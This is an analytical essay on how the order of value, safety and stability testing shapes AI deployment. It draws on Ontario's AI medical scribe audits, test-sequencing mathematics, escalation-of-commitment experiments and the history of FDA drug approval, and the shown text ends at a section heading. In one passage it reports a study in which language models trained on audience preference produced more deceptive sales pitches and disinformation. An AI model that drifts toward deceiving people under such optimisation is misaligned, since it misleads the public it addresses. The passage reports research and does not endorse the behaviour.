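# How the order of validation stages shapes what gets tested in AI deployment

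## What validation stages are and what their order can change

Companies and public bodies usually test a product in validation stages before they rely on it. Each stage is a period of testing that should answer one question about the product before anyone commits more money or people to it, and the questions can come in different orders. Suppose an insurer gives an AI assistant to fifty claims handlers for three months. The handlers clear their letters faster, the finance department calculates a saving, and the board approves a rollout to two thousand staff. Somebody then asks for the first time whether the assistant gives the same answer to the same claim on different days, and whether it ever tells a policyholder something false that makes them lose their cover. The answers may well turn out fine, but the insurer has now approved a budget, promised a saving and increased the number of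 customers whom a mistake could affect. It might therefore examine some things less carefully than if it had asked the questions in another order.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the international definition of validation that is standard among engineers: confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The definition doesn't specify whose requirements count. A hospital manager who requires lower costs and a patient who requires the right prescription can both demand validation of the same software but want different tests.

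A stage ends at a gate, which is the decision to go on, change the product or stop. In the formal testing that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes in *Evaluate*, testers freeze a version of the system, and the results determine whether it goes into production. A gate is binding if a bad result stops the product, and advisory if someone can overrule the result. One process can contain both kinds. In *Validation and verification*, the College of Policing tells British police forces to put test results before an ethics body, and then to get sign-off from the head of information security and the chief constable. The tool can't go ahead without both signatures, but the ethics body only scrutinises, so its review is advisory unless the force has given it a veto.

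Exposure is the number of people a product can harm while a question about it is still unanswered. A surrogate measure is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as using minutes saved to judge whether work has improved. Quick surrogates are usually available for value but often not for harm, so value results tend to be ready first, even if nobody planned that order.

### One product and three kinds of test

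Different tests of the same product can give very different results. One example is AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's note. Ontario has tested them more publicly than most places.

A value test checks whether users, buyers or the maker gain from the product. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, commissioned one from a Toronto hospital's research centre, the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation, to validate the scribes' "value proposition". In the centre's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024), nine clinicians who saw simulated patients spent an average of 329 seconds on documentation without a scribe and 100 seconds with one. Another 152 used scribes in 17,415 real appointments and reported that their weekly administrative work fell from 14.3 hours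 to 11.0. About 82% wanted to keep using them. The scribes passed, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which measure stands in for value, since documentation time fell by 69.5% in the simulation and reported administrative hours fell by less than a quarter in practice. OntarioMD listed "70% to 90% less time spent on paperwork" first among its highlights, followed by the hours saved each week.

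A safety test checks whether the product harms users or others, through faults or misuse. When Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, was choosing which AI scribes to approve, it sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals check the notes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, including the statement "no masses found" when nobody on the recording had discussed masses.

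A stability test checks whether the product performs the same across repeated tries, conditions, sites and time. Ontario barely tested for this. Vendors made their notes offline and had to attest only that the notes were unedited, so they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best attempt. The results still show some sign of instability. Of the 17 systems that missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, six did so in both and eleven in only one.

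A system can be consistent without being correct. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, score consistency on that task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, and average the scores over tasks. A system that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A system that always fails also scores 1, so an AI scribe that writes down the wrong drug on every run would count as perfectly consistent. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues also found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

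They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average hides rare disasters. Their safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its severity, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and commits the most severe violation in the other 1% scores 0.99. The outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* gives a milder example, in which the total hid a lower score for accuracy. Assessors compared 18 pairs of notes and gave the AI notes a higher total (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6) but a lower accuracy score (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy may be noise.

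Errors in a test do not show that patients were harmed, and there are fair replies to the Ontario findings. Clinicians in the 2024 evaluation said they always checked the notes before saving them. That evaluation also compared the accuracy of six products and rarely found critical errors, though every product left things out. CP24 (2026) reported that the responsible minister answered the audit by pointing out that humans are still part of the process. However, the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the tools change fast and that the findings cover those in use up to summer 2025.

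In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that a proper safety test compares the scribe's notes with those doctors would otherwise have written, since exhausted doctors make mistakes too. They consider the safety question still unanswered. They say the question of value was answered first because early evaluations naturally focus on a technology's main promise, and because vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data when many scribes fall outside the rules for medical devices.

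### Test order, exposure order and commitment order

The claim that a firm "did safety first" can refer to three different sequences.

Test order is the sequence in which the tests run, and it is the order that appears on a project plan. Running a cheap, decisive test early can save money, whatever it tests.

Exposure order is the sequence in which people become exposed to a product's effects. Testers can limit exposure during testing. The College of Policing recommends letting a small group of officers try a tool on live data, provided that the output does not affect members of the public and the force locks the tool so it cannot change during the trial. Ontario's value test, by contrast, involved real patients in 17,415 appointments, months before the purchasing agency checked any notes for wrong drugs. More than 5,000 physicians have since joined the programme, with no reported harm to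 patients, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. If they used scribes at the same rate as the 2024 volunteers, they would record roughly 570,000 appointments in the time the evaluation took.

Commitment order is the sequence in which decisions become hard to reverse. Signing contracts, retraining staff, discontinuing an older system and publicly announcing savings all make it harder to act on bad news, even if no customer has used the product yet. Some early commitment is unavoidable. The Digital Transformation Agency accepts that a buyer may have to install and integrate a purchased system before formal testing can begin. In Ontario, the approved list took effect in April 2025, and three of the Auditor General of Ontario's five recommendations on scribes apply only to future purchases.

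### Safety first on paper

A company can test safety first and still let the value result decide whether to launch. For example, a bank's red team, the people it pays to attack its own products, might report in January that a new chatbot reveals account details in one conversation out of 400. A pilot in March then shows a 12% saving. In April, the launch committee approves the chatbot under a rule that any saving above 10% goes ahead, with the January report attached as background reading. Testing safety even earlier would not change the decision, because the safety gate would still be advisory and the value gate binding.

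Ontario's purchase of AI scribes came close to this. Bidders first had to attest that their systems met requirements that included security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did were then scored out of 530 points, with a pass mark of 371. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). No single criterion had a minimum, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still score up to 407. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed with 393 without those 12 points.

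Accuracy was outweighed here mostly by local presence, privacy and legal terms, and willingness to sign the standard contract, not by the hours that doctors save. So the case is better evidence of how a safety gate becomes advisory than of how a measured saving overrides a measured harm. Supply Ontario rejects the criticism of its weights, saying that the mandatory and scored requirements together gave enough emphasis to security, accuracy and bias, but it has agreed to set minimum scores in future. Its defence is weaker because nobody verified the attestations. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment, although the rules allowed bidders to offer a date for such documents instead. In April 2025, England's health service introduced what appears to be a binding gate when it told hospitals and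 clinicians to use only scribes that had undergone a safety assessment and been registered with the medical-device regulator.

### Risks to look for in each case

Some kinds of harm slip past a short trial with willing users more easily than others. Six are worth looking for every time.

- Rare harms happen too seldom to show up in a small trial; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that answers safely in a beta test and reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.
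- Slow harms build up over months or years, as they would if junior doctors who edit notes instead of writing them lost practice in clinical reasoning, a concern that Medical Economics (2026) reports from a review of scribes.
- Harms to third parties fall on people who neither bought the product nor use it, like the Ontario patients whose details an unapproved transcription tool sent to a hospital's current and former staff in 2024.
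- Harms to subgroups disappear in an average: in one comparison of 710 emergency visits, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) summarises, AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults and were worse for children.
- Misuse is harm that somebody does with the product on purpose, and cooperative testers will not reveal it, yet the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* requires load tests and only advises adversarial ones.
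- Failures in combination appear when the product meets another system or person, as in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), where two scribes carried 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 mistakes into the medical note.

One product can carry several of these risks at once. Klang (2026) argues that a small error in a scribe's note can compound slowly, because other staff copy the note and other AI tools summarise and reuse it.

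Exposure matters most for detecting rare harms. As a rough illustration, suppose a scribe makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 appointments. Ontario's entire 2024 evaluation would then have contained fewer than two such errors on average, and somebody would have had to compare the affected note with the conversation it recorded to find one. If 5,000 physicians worked at the same rate for the same number of weeks, the error would occur about 57 times.

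### What case studies can and cannot show

Six cases are useful to compare: drug trials, the launch of the Boeing 737 MAX, a hospital model for predicting sepsis, an update to ChatGPT, companies' AI pilot projects, and AI laboratories' internal use of their most advanced models. They differ in who decides whether a product can go ahead. In some a regulator can refuse it, and in others the maker alone decides. They also differ in how easily that decision can be undone, since a developer can withdraw a chatbot update far more easily than an airline can replace a fleet. All six have left enough of a public record to work out, at least roughly, who tested what and when.

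Relying on that record also weakens the method, because investigators write long reports about failures. A company that proved its product's value first, found a fault later and quietly repaired it leaves no such report. Case studies can therefore show how an early value result leads people to neglect some other question, but not how common this is. Measuring that would require choosing a sample of products before knowing how they turned out, recording the order of their tests and counting the failures. Even in a well-documented case, a disaster after a value-first launch does not prove that the order caused it. The order matters only if a test that would have caught the fault was available at the time and a bad result would have stopped the deployment.

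## When the order of tests matters

In the simplest case, the order of the tests affects only the cost of testing. An example is the inspection of manufactured goods, where an item has to pass several tests, each with a known cost and a known chance of failing the item, and inspection stops at the first failure. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar suggest in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* that the same model could help with evaluating projects and with final tests before satellite launches. The model also fits a company that puts candidate products through a value test and a safety test, with a binding gate after each.

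### The cheapest order

The expected cost of testing is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. This holds if failures are independent, meaning that a candidate's result on one test gives no information about its chances on another. Cheap tests that reject many candidates should go early, because a candidate that fails one test needs no others.

We can prove this by comparing two neighbouring tests, A and B, in any sequence. Test A costs *a* and fails a share *p* of candidates. Test B costs *b* and fails a share *q*. If A goes first, each candidate that reaches the pair costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, since only those that pass A go on to B. If B goes first, the average is *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. The first average equals *a* + *b* − *pb* and the second equals *a* + *b* − *qa*, so A should go first if *pb* is larger than *qa*, or equivalently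 if *a*/*p* is smaller than *b*/*q*.

Swapping the pair doesn't change the cost of the other tests. Earlier tests have already run, and the same share of candidates, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), passes the pair and reaches the later tests in either order. Any sequence that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total cost. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the tests in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure.

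Reller (1987), in *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing*, found the same rule in several earlier studies of fault-finding in machines, where the engineer should start with the part most likely, per unit of cost, to end the search. The problem gets harder when some tests must come before others, as when a buyer must install software before anyone can time its users. Wei, Coolen and colleagues, in *Sequential testing of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, note that the problem is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With only two tests, one can work out both orders and compare them.

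Suppose a value test costs $10,000 per candidate and fails 60% of candidates, while a safety test costs $60,000 and fails 20%. The ratio of cost to failure rate is about $17,000 for the value test and $300,000 for the safety test, so the value test should go first. Every candidate then takes the value test and 40% go on to the safety test, at an average cost of $10,000 + 0.4 × $60,000 = $34,000. With the safety test first, the average is $60,000 + 0.8 × $10,000 = $68,000. The same 32% of candidates pass both tests in either order.

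The value test goes first here only because it is cheap and rejects many products. If an automated scan could find the same unsafe products at a cost of 3, testing safety first would be slightly cheaper. It would cost 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 11.2 for testing value first.

The order of the tests doesn't change which products get through, even when the tests make mistakes. In Reller's model, a test can miss a real fault, but the chance that a faulty product passes every test is the same in any order. So as long as both gates are binding and the tests harm nobody, the order affects how much a company spends but not what it releases. Anyone who thinks that testing value first is dangerous therefore has to identify a condition of this calculation that fails in practice.

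### Harm during the value test

A value test often involves real people, and an unsafe product can hurt them if the safety test hasn't been run first. Suppose an unsafe candidate does harm worth *H* in total to the customers in a pilot, and the safety test harms nobody and finds every unsafe candidate. With value first, all the unsafe candidates, a fifth of the total, go through the pilot, so the average cost rises from 34 to 34 + 0.2*H*. With safety first, none of them reach the pilot and the cost stays at 68. Value first is better only if *H* is below 170, or $170,000 per unsafe product.

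That sum counts everyone's losses. A developer who bears a tenth of the harm compares 34 + 0.02*H* with 68, and so prefers value first until *H* reaches 1,700. When *H* is between 170 and 1,700, the order that gives the developer the smaller loss gives the larger total loss. At *H* = 1,000, the total loss is 234 with value first and 68 with safety first, but the developer's own loss is 54 with value first and 68 with safety first.

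A tenth is only an illustration, since the real share depends on liability law, insurance and reputation. But developers commonly bear only part of the harm. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that when organisations use language models to sell or persuade, the public typically bears the harm from deception and disinformation, unless a court holds the organisation liable.

The threshold also depends on how good the safety test is. If it finds only half of the unsafe candidates, running it first protects fewer people, and testing value first is better up to *H* = 350. The risk of the value test matters too. In Ontario's evaluation of AI scribes, real appointments could have put patients at risk, but simulated ones did not. A company that can measure value in a simulation, or by silent deployment (running the system on live data without showing anyone its output), gets most of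 the saving from testing value first while exposing people to little of the risk. But these methods may not reveal whether people will use the product.

### Selection by the value test

Independence often fails as well, because the same feature can make a product both attractive and unsafe. For example, a sales chatbot that exaggerates may sell more. Suppose unsafe candidates pass the value test 80% of the time and safe ones only 30%. Out of 100 candidates, 16 of the 20 unsafe ones pass, along with 24 of the 80 safe ones. The total is still 40, so the testing costs are still 34 and 68. But 40% of the candidates that pass are now unsafe, compared with 20% of the original 100.

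This argument against testing value first is weaker than it seems. If the safety test applies the same pass mark to every product and finds every unsafe one, the same 24 products pass both tests in either order, and testing value first changes only the mix of products that the safety team sees.

The mix of safe and unsafe candidates matters if the team has calibrated its safety test on unselected candidates. Suppose it has found that a fifth of candidates are unsafe, so it rejects the riskiest fifth of whatever arrives. If the safety test comes first, the team rejects all 20 unsafe candidates. If the value test comes first, only 40 candidates reach the safety test and the team rejects eight of them, so the company releases 32 products, eight of which are unsafe. A fixed pass mark avoids this, but the team could still underestimate the remaining risk. If the safety test misses one unsafe product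 in ten, about 2% of the candidates that pass it will be unsafe if they were unselected, compared with about 6% if they had already passed the value test.

Redesign between the stages is a bigger problem, because the two tests then examine different products. An experiment by El and Zou gives some idea of what can happen when developers improve a model on a commercial measure. The researchers had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 personas chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained each model on the version the majority preferred. Another language model then checked the texts for deception and other harms.

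Harmful output became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. When training also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's, the one exception. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Most of the output was therefore still harmless, and the effect depends on the model and the task. The audience was artificial, although real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

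Safety tests run on these models before the training would have tested different models from the ones the training produced. Redesign is therefore a problem whether safety or value is tested first. If a company changes its product in response to the value test, any earlier safety result is out of date, and somebody has to test the changed version again. Freezing the product before formal testing, as Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends, deals with this problem whichever test comes first.

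### Budgets and deadlines

The cheapest-order rule assumes that there is always enough money and time for the next test. When there isn't, the company has to delay or reduce the last test. For example, a company might have 65 to spend on a product that needs a value test costing 10 and a safety test costing 60. Running the value test first would leave 55 for the safety test, while running the safety test first would leave 5 for the value test. If the company waits until it has more money, the order still makes no difference to what it releases. If it runs a smaller version of the last test instead, the order matters because it determines which test is reduced.

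Deadlines have the same effect. Say a chatbot has a dangerous fault in one conversation out of 1,000, and the schedule allows 12 weeks of safety testing at 250 conversations a week. The testers then have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If the value pilot overruns by five weeks and the launch date stays the same, they get through 1,750 conversations instead of 3,000, and their chance falls to 83%. The risk of missing the fault has more than tripled, from 5% to 17%, even though nobody decided to lower the standard.

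Wei and colleagues avoid this in their model by letting inspection continue until it reaches a required level of confidence. A company could similarly base its safety gate on the number of conversations tested instead of a date, so that an unfinished test would delay the launch. Few commercial teams will like that, especially after a successful pilot, but it lets the people who caused the overrun see its effects.

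### Pass marks after a success

Managers might also become more lenient about safety once they know that a product makes money. The classic evidence for a similar effect comes from research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a choice that is going badly. In the original experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) asked 240 undergraduates to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. About half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

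The students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division more money after bad results than after good ones. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a decision want to prove that it was right.

Attempts to reproduce that pattern have had mixed results. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) noted many successful replications and extensions, but its own experiments, which used decisions about advertising or product design, found no such effect on average across seven comparisons with 365 students. It also describes an earlier replication by Singer and Singer in which 96 people who saw bad results reinvested only 46%. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found that participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication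 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 people, using a plan registered in advance, and found that bad news had the opposite effect. The table gives the share of the new money that participants put into a division they had chosen themselves.

| Experiment | After bad results | After good results |
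|---|---|---|
| Staw | 65% | 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues (average of seven comparisons) | 54% | 55% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

Dhanda and colleagues replicated one part of Staw's result, that people give more money to a division they chose themselves. After bad results, people who had made the first choice gave that division $8.4 million, while people who had inherited the choice gave it $7.0 million. After good results, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. Bad results therefore led both groups to give less.

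It is hard to say how much of this applies to real companies. Armstrong and colleagues object that none of the experiments showed anyone making a mistake, because participants had too little information to tell which division was the better investment. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) adds that most such experiments use hypothetical scenarios and almost none test personal responsibility with real consequences. Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, and found that people did react differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment.

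Managers' past mistakes can also affect whether they stop a failing project. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with innovation managers. After wrongly dropping a promising project, managers expected to regret dropping another, and those who cared most about gains then persisted more with a failing one. After persisting too long with a bad project, managers expected to regret doing so again, and were more willing to stop unless they cared strongly about avoiding losses.

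None of these experiments involved a product that passed a value test and then failed a safety test, so the idea that the safety threshold drifts is an inference from them. I think many managers would agree that the inference is reasonable when the person who chose the product also judges the safety result. In the first example, with independent failures, suppose that managers who have seen a good pilot approve half of the products that fail the safety test. Out of 100 candidates, the company would then release 36, four of them unsafe, whereas a strict gate would release only the 32 safe ones.

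The same leniency could affect the value mark if the safety test came first. A team that has spent 60 on proving a product safe may not want to hear that it saves nobody any time, and may release a useless product. One remedy for both problems is to have somebody else make the later decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. Writing down the pass marks before either test starts would also help, and takes almost no effort.

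### How far the case for value first reaches

Testing value first saves money that can pay for safety testing, which strengthens the cost argument for that order. A company with 100 ideas would spend 6,800 if it tested safety first, and 60 of its 100 safety tests would go to products that fail the value test. If it tested value first with the same budget, it would spend 1,000 on value tests and have 5,800 left for safety tests on the 40 surviving products, or 145 each. Each safety test could cost more than twice as much, and all of them would go to products that people might use.

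This works only if the company spends the saving on safety and drops the products that fail, and neither is certain. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions that New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme even though its pilot reportedly had an error rate of 100%.

Many companies also repair a product that fails instead of abandoning it. Sampath Kumar and colleagues extended the cheapest-order rule to cover such repairs by placing each test according to the probability that it ends the testing. If a company keeps repairing a product until it passes the value test, that test never ends the testing, so the company always has to run the safety test too. Leaving aside the cost of repairs and repeat tests, testing value first would then cost 10 + 60 = 70 in the example, and testing safety first would cost 60 + 0.8 × 10 =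 68. The cost argument for testing value first is therefore strong for a company that drops most of its ideas, but weak for a flagship product that the board intends to launch whatever happens.

Companies can also split the safety test into a quick scan and a full test. If the scan costs 1 and finds half of the unsafe candidates, the cheapest sequence is the scan, then the value test, then the full safety test. This costs 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.36 × 60 = 31.6, compared with 34 for testing value first, and it halves the number of unsafe products in the pilot.

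The other argument for value first is moral. If a product doesn't work, there is no benefit to set against its risks, and nobody should have to bear them. Raji and colleagues argue for asking first whether a system works, because critics and policymakers too often assume it does and go on to debate the fairness or transparency of products that should never have been on the market. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. One of their examples is a Michigan system that falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

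However, a product that works for its buyer can still fail the people it affects. In another of their cases, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students in Britain. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the evidence. A value test that counted suspected cheats would have rated the system a success. Raji and colleagues also count missing safety features, failures under attack and unexpected interactions with users as failures of function, and much of that belongs in a stability or safety test. Their argument therefore supports checking early whether a product does its job properly much more strongly than it supports checking early whether it saves money.

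Even a proper test of function need not come first. Raji and colleagues (2022) call functionality "a necessary first step" towards protecting people, but safety is necessary too, and drug developers usually run small safety trials before they find out whether a drug works. A test of function may itself expose people to harm, since some failures of general-purpose AI may appear only in realistic use (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report*, 2024). Some harms also arise because a system works well. Raji and colleagues considered fears of highly capable AI premature in 2022, because a system has to work before it can work too well. Once it does work, a good result on function makes misuse more worrying. For example, a tool for writing disinformation is more dangerous if people believe what it writes.

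The moral argument is still right that acceptable risk depends on benefit. Most people would accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a headache pill, so a company can't set a sensible safety threshold without some idea of its product's benefit. But if it sets the threshold after a good result on the value test, the product's sponsors will be tempted to decide that the benefit justifies whatever harm turns up. The company could instead agree, before either test, on how much risk each level of benefit would justify. An insurer might allow its claims assistant one serious error in 100,000 letters if the tool only saves staff time, and two if it also gets sick policyholders their money a month sooner.

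## Drug trials and approval before benefit is confirmed

US law usually requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also let companies sell some drugs before anyone knows whether patients who take them live longer or feel better. Both routes have been in use for more than thirty years, and researchers have tracked the outcomes of hundreds of approvals. Medicine therefore offers better evidence than most fields on what happens when a product goes on sale before one of its tests.

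### The ordinary sequence

A company begins with laboratory and animal studies, then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. Its application includes the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trials. Reviewers have 30 days to respond, and can delay or stop the trial with a clinical hold if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. Human trials then run in phases, each with more people than the last. The figures in the table come from *Step 3* of the FDA's guide for patients.

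| Stage | Main question | Typical size and length | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Is the drug safe enough to try in people? | No human volunteers | The FDA allows the trial or puts it on hold |
| Phase 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 people, several months | About 70% of drugs go on |
| Phase 2 | What side effects do patients have, and how should the main trial work? | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | About 33% go on |
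| Phase 3 | Does the drug benefit patients, and does it have less common side effects? | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% go on |
| Approval | Do the benefits outweigh the known risks? | Normally two large controlled trials | The FDA approves or refuses |
| Monitoring after sale (phase 4) | What other harms appear in wider use? | Several thousand patients in trials, plus everyone who takes the drug | The FDA can add warnings or withdraw approval |

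Multiplying the three percentages together, only about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

Phase 1 is a small safety test, while phase 3 mainly tests value, meaning benefit to patients. An FDA chemist also examines how the company makes the drug and controls its quality, which is something like a stability test. The company usually decides whether to go from one phase to the next, but the FDA can stop it from starting human trials or selling the drug.

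Phase 2 eliminates more than twice the share of drugs that phase 1 does, so the cheapest-order rule might well put it first. The actual order limits exposure because researchers look for serious side effects in a few dozen people before giving the drug to several hundred patients.

### Safety in 1938 and efficacy in 1962

In 1937, a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, killed over 100 people because it contained a poisonous solvent, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year, and from then on manufacturers had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

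For the next 24 years, drug makers had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. A company could legally sell a harmless pill that did nothing, and a sick person who relied on it might miss a treatment that worked. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many drugs, where pharmacologists explained how a typical drug study differed from a well-controlled one. According to the FDA, Congress finally acted because of thalidomide, a German sleeping pill associated with the births of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the US market.

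Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but Congress used the occasion to address efficacy as well. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to show that a drug was safe and effective before marketing it. According to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the agency also had to assess the efficacy of every drug introduced since 1938. Requiring evidence of efficacy before marketing fits the moral argument for testing value early.

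Selling a drug only after both tests has practical advantages. Researchers decide how many people take a drug in a trial, but they lose that control once doctors can prescribe it. Patients may refuse to join a trial that could give them a placebo when they can get the real drug from a pharmacy. A company that already earns money from a drug has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. Its managers may also resist bad news about a product they have backed, although experiments on escalation of commitment give only mixed support for this.

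### Rare harms and early doses

Even a drug that passes every phase can have harms that nobody has seen. If a drug causes liver failure in a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among the *n* trial patients who take it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no cases. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them could have liver failure.

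In practice, the lowest rate a trial can rule out is usually higher than that. A phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients is at the top of the usual range, and if half of them take a placebo or another treatment, only 1,500 take the new drug and the limit rises to 1 in 500. The Hospitalist reports that Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues found that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. A harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in such a trial, however many people join. The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise the harm as an effect of the drug. They might notice one case of a very rare liver disease, but one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients is easy to miss because some patients would have had heart attacks anyway.

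Ross and colleagues later tracked 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that, after a median of 11.7 years, about 32% of the drugs had a safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act. There were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals. So few withdrawals suggest that the sequence keeps most of the worst drugs off the market, but it leaves doctors and patients to discover many harms after sale.

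The order of the tests can also lead researchers to choose too high a dose for cancer drugs. In a traditional phase 1 cancer trial, researchers give small groups of patients increasing doses until the side effects become too severe, then take the highest tolerable dose into the next phase. This suits older chemotherapy, where more of the drug generally kills more cancer cells. But many newer drugs block a particular molecule, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose may add only side effects. Researchers also often judge whether a dose is tolerable from the first few weeks of treatment, although patients may take the drug for years.

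Later phases test whether that dose works, but often nobody checks whether half the dose would work as well. As Zettler (2025) points out in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, a badly chosen dose can cause avoidable toxicity and may affect survival. The company has in effect committed to a dose when it knows least about the drug's benefits.

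### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA may be a real example of deadlines cutting short the final checks, though this is disputed. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews, and in return the agency aims to reach decisions by a set date. Since 1997, the target has been ten months for most drugs and six for those with priority.

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

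*Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, describes a correction Carpenter published that July. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The new figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Only 28% of the drugs counted as near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined the period differently. The correction cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Because those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, reclassifying a few more could change the ratio again.

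Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and found that approvals piled up just before deadlines. Drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawal, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last part of the review, when officials work on the label and on plans for managing risks. If that is right, the FDA might have approved many of the same drugs a month later, but with better warnings.

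Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagree in *Time Enough for Safety*. When they corrected errors in the data and allowed for other plausible explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending its own record, but the objection is serious. For instance, drugs with worrying side effects may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but they would be riskier regardless of the deadline.

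The later study of 222 drugs also found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline, although it shares five years of approvals with the 2008 study. Deadlines plausibly weaken the final checks, but nobody has settled whether they do. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines might do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

### Approval on a surrogate measure

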